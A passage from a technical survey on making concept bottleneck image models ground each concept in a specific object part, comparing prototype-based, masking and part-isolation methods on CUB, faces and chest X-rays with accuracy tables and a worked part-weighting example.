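A stricter solution is to remove the other parts from the input. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) cut the image into parts with a segmentation network and blank out everything else around each one. The model compares each part with prototypes, which are real image parts from the training set, and takes its concepts from the prototype it selects. A table shows every prototype beside its concepts, so users can look for mistakes. On pictures of coloured digits with some deliberately wrong labels, correcting the table raised concept accuracy from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent.

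When everything but one part of the image is blanked out, the blanked pixels can't affect the model's comparison. On CUB, however, Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole photograph as a single part. The model selects a picture that resembles the entire photograph and copies all of that picture's concepts, including those for the wing and tail. This is close to recognising the species and looking up its attributes. The table at least makes the shortcut visible, since each prototype is plainly a picture of a whole bird.

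Some methods separate the object from its background, but this doesn't ensure that a model uses the part it names. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, defines each concept as a part with an attribute, such as "head: streamlined front profile". This wording helps models that link images and text find the right region. The method also groups the image into objects, so that a person's head can't count as evidence for a fish. The paper reports more faithful explanations and competitive accuracy. But a bird's head and wing belong to the same object, so excluding evidence from other objects doesn't stop a model from using one as evidence for the other.

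*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) argues for masking the input rather than the deep features. Its first stage finds the object's parts but then merges them into a single mask, so this method, too, removes only the background.

Aniraj and colleagues extended this approach to separate parts. Their first stage outlines the parts, and their second processes each part in isolation, with early masking. The outlines have to be strict. Soft outlines let a little information through, and the parts discovered with them matched CUB's keypoints less well than those from a model without the second stage. With strict outlines the parts matched much better, with an adjusted Rand index of 73.9 compared with 50.3. Each part had to contain the evidence for its attributes, because information from outside it was blocked.

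Part specificity on CUB rose only from 0.035 to 0.056. One reason may be that the model chooses for itself which part to use for each attribute. If $S_{ck}$ is the score for concept $c$ computed from part $k$, the final score is

$$\hat y_c=\sum_k W_{ck}S_{ck},\qquad W_{ck}=\frac{e^{S_{ck}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{cj}}}$$

Suppose the wing gives "wing colour: black" a score of 1 and the head gives it a score of 3. The wing's weight is 0.12 and the head's is 0.88, so the final score is 2.76, and almost all of it comes from the head. The model can still use the head as a proxy for the wing, but this is now visible in the weights.

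By contrast, Ramachandram's model fixes which part each concept uses but lets features from different parts mix. Combining this fixed assignment with isolated parts would force a wing score to come from the pixels inside the wing's outline. The rest of the bird could then affect the score only by changing where the outline is drawn, as in IsoPartFormer.

### Accuracy, annotation and lost context

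Making concepts more local has cost little species accuracy on CUB:

| Model | Species accuracy (%) | Compared with (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, ResNet34 | 81.1 | Standard CBM, 79.1 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 75.2 | VLG-CBM, 76.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 60.9 | Post-hoc CBM, 58.9 |
| Colamonaco and colleagues | 63.4 | Standard CBM, 63.6 |

The rows use different networks and training settings, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The last row doesn't show how much locality reduces performance, because its model treats each photograph as one part.

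The small losses in accuracy make these models more useful, but they are also a reason to doubt that the models rely only on the named parts. When Saralajew and colleagues limited a network to small patches, its concept scores identified far fewer species. A model that stopped using species cues from outside the named parts should lose accuracy too, unless it learned to use new evidence within those parts.

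Annotation is probably a smaller obstacle than it once seemed. Huang and colleagues needed only a list of which concepts belong to the same part, and Ramachandram needed as few as 27 photographs with keypoints. EA-CBM needs outlines or boxes, which take longer to draw than keypoints, but its accuracy with 5 per cent of the annotations was within 1.6 points of its accuracy with all of them. These are the annotations needed to place the model's evidence on the named part. Checking that the model depends on that evidence also requires marked parts in the test photographs.

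Losing context can be more expensive. Aniraj and colleagues compared attribute predictions from isolated parts with those from a model that processed the whole image:

| Dataset | Whole image | Isolated parts | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (average precision, %) | 34.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Faces (average precision, %) | 72.0 | 63.5 | 73.9 |
| Chest X-rays (area under the ROC curve, %) | 87.6 | 81.0 | 88.4 |

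The researchers take the small loss on CUB as a sign that local features describe its attributes well enough. The loss may also be small because the model can still predict a wing attribute from an isolated head. Adding the two sets of scores more than recovered the losses, so the researchers argue that users don't have to choose between accuracy and local reasoning. But the combined score again depends on the whole image, so a user who wants to know what the wing alone shows has to use the less accurate score. Processing the parts separately also makes the model about 2.1 times slower.

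Hidden parts are also a problem. In Ramachandram's model, the attention weights for each part always sum to 1, so when the legs are under water, the leg query still collects features from elsewhere in the photograph, and the model computes a leg colour from them. The alignment loss excludes parts that aren't visible, so it doesn't train the query for this case. A model that isolates parts would have no leg patches to use and could mark the legs as not visible.
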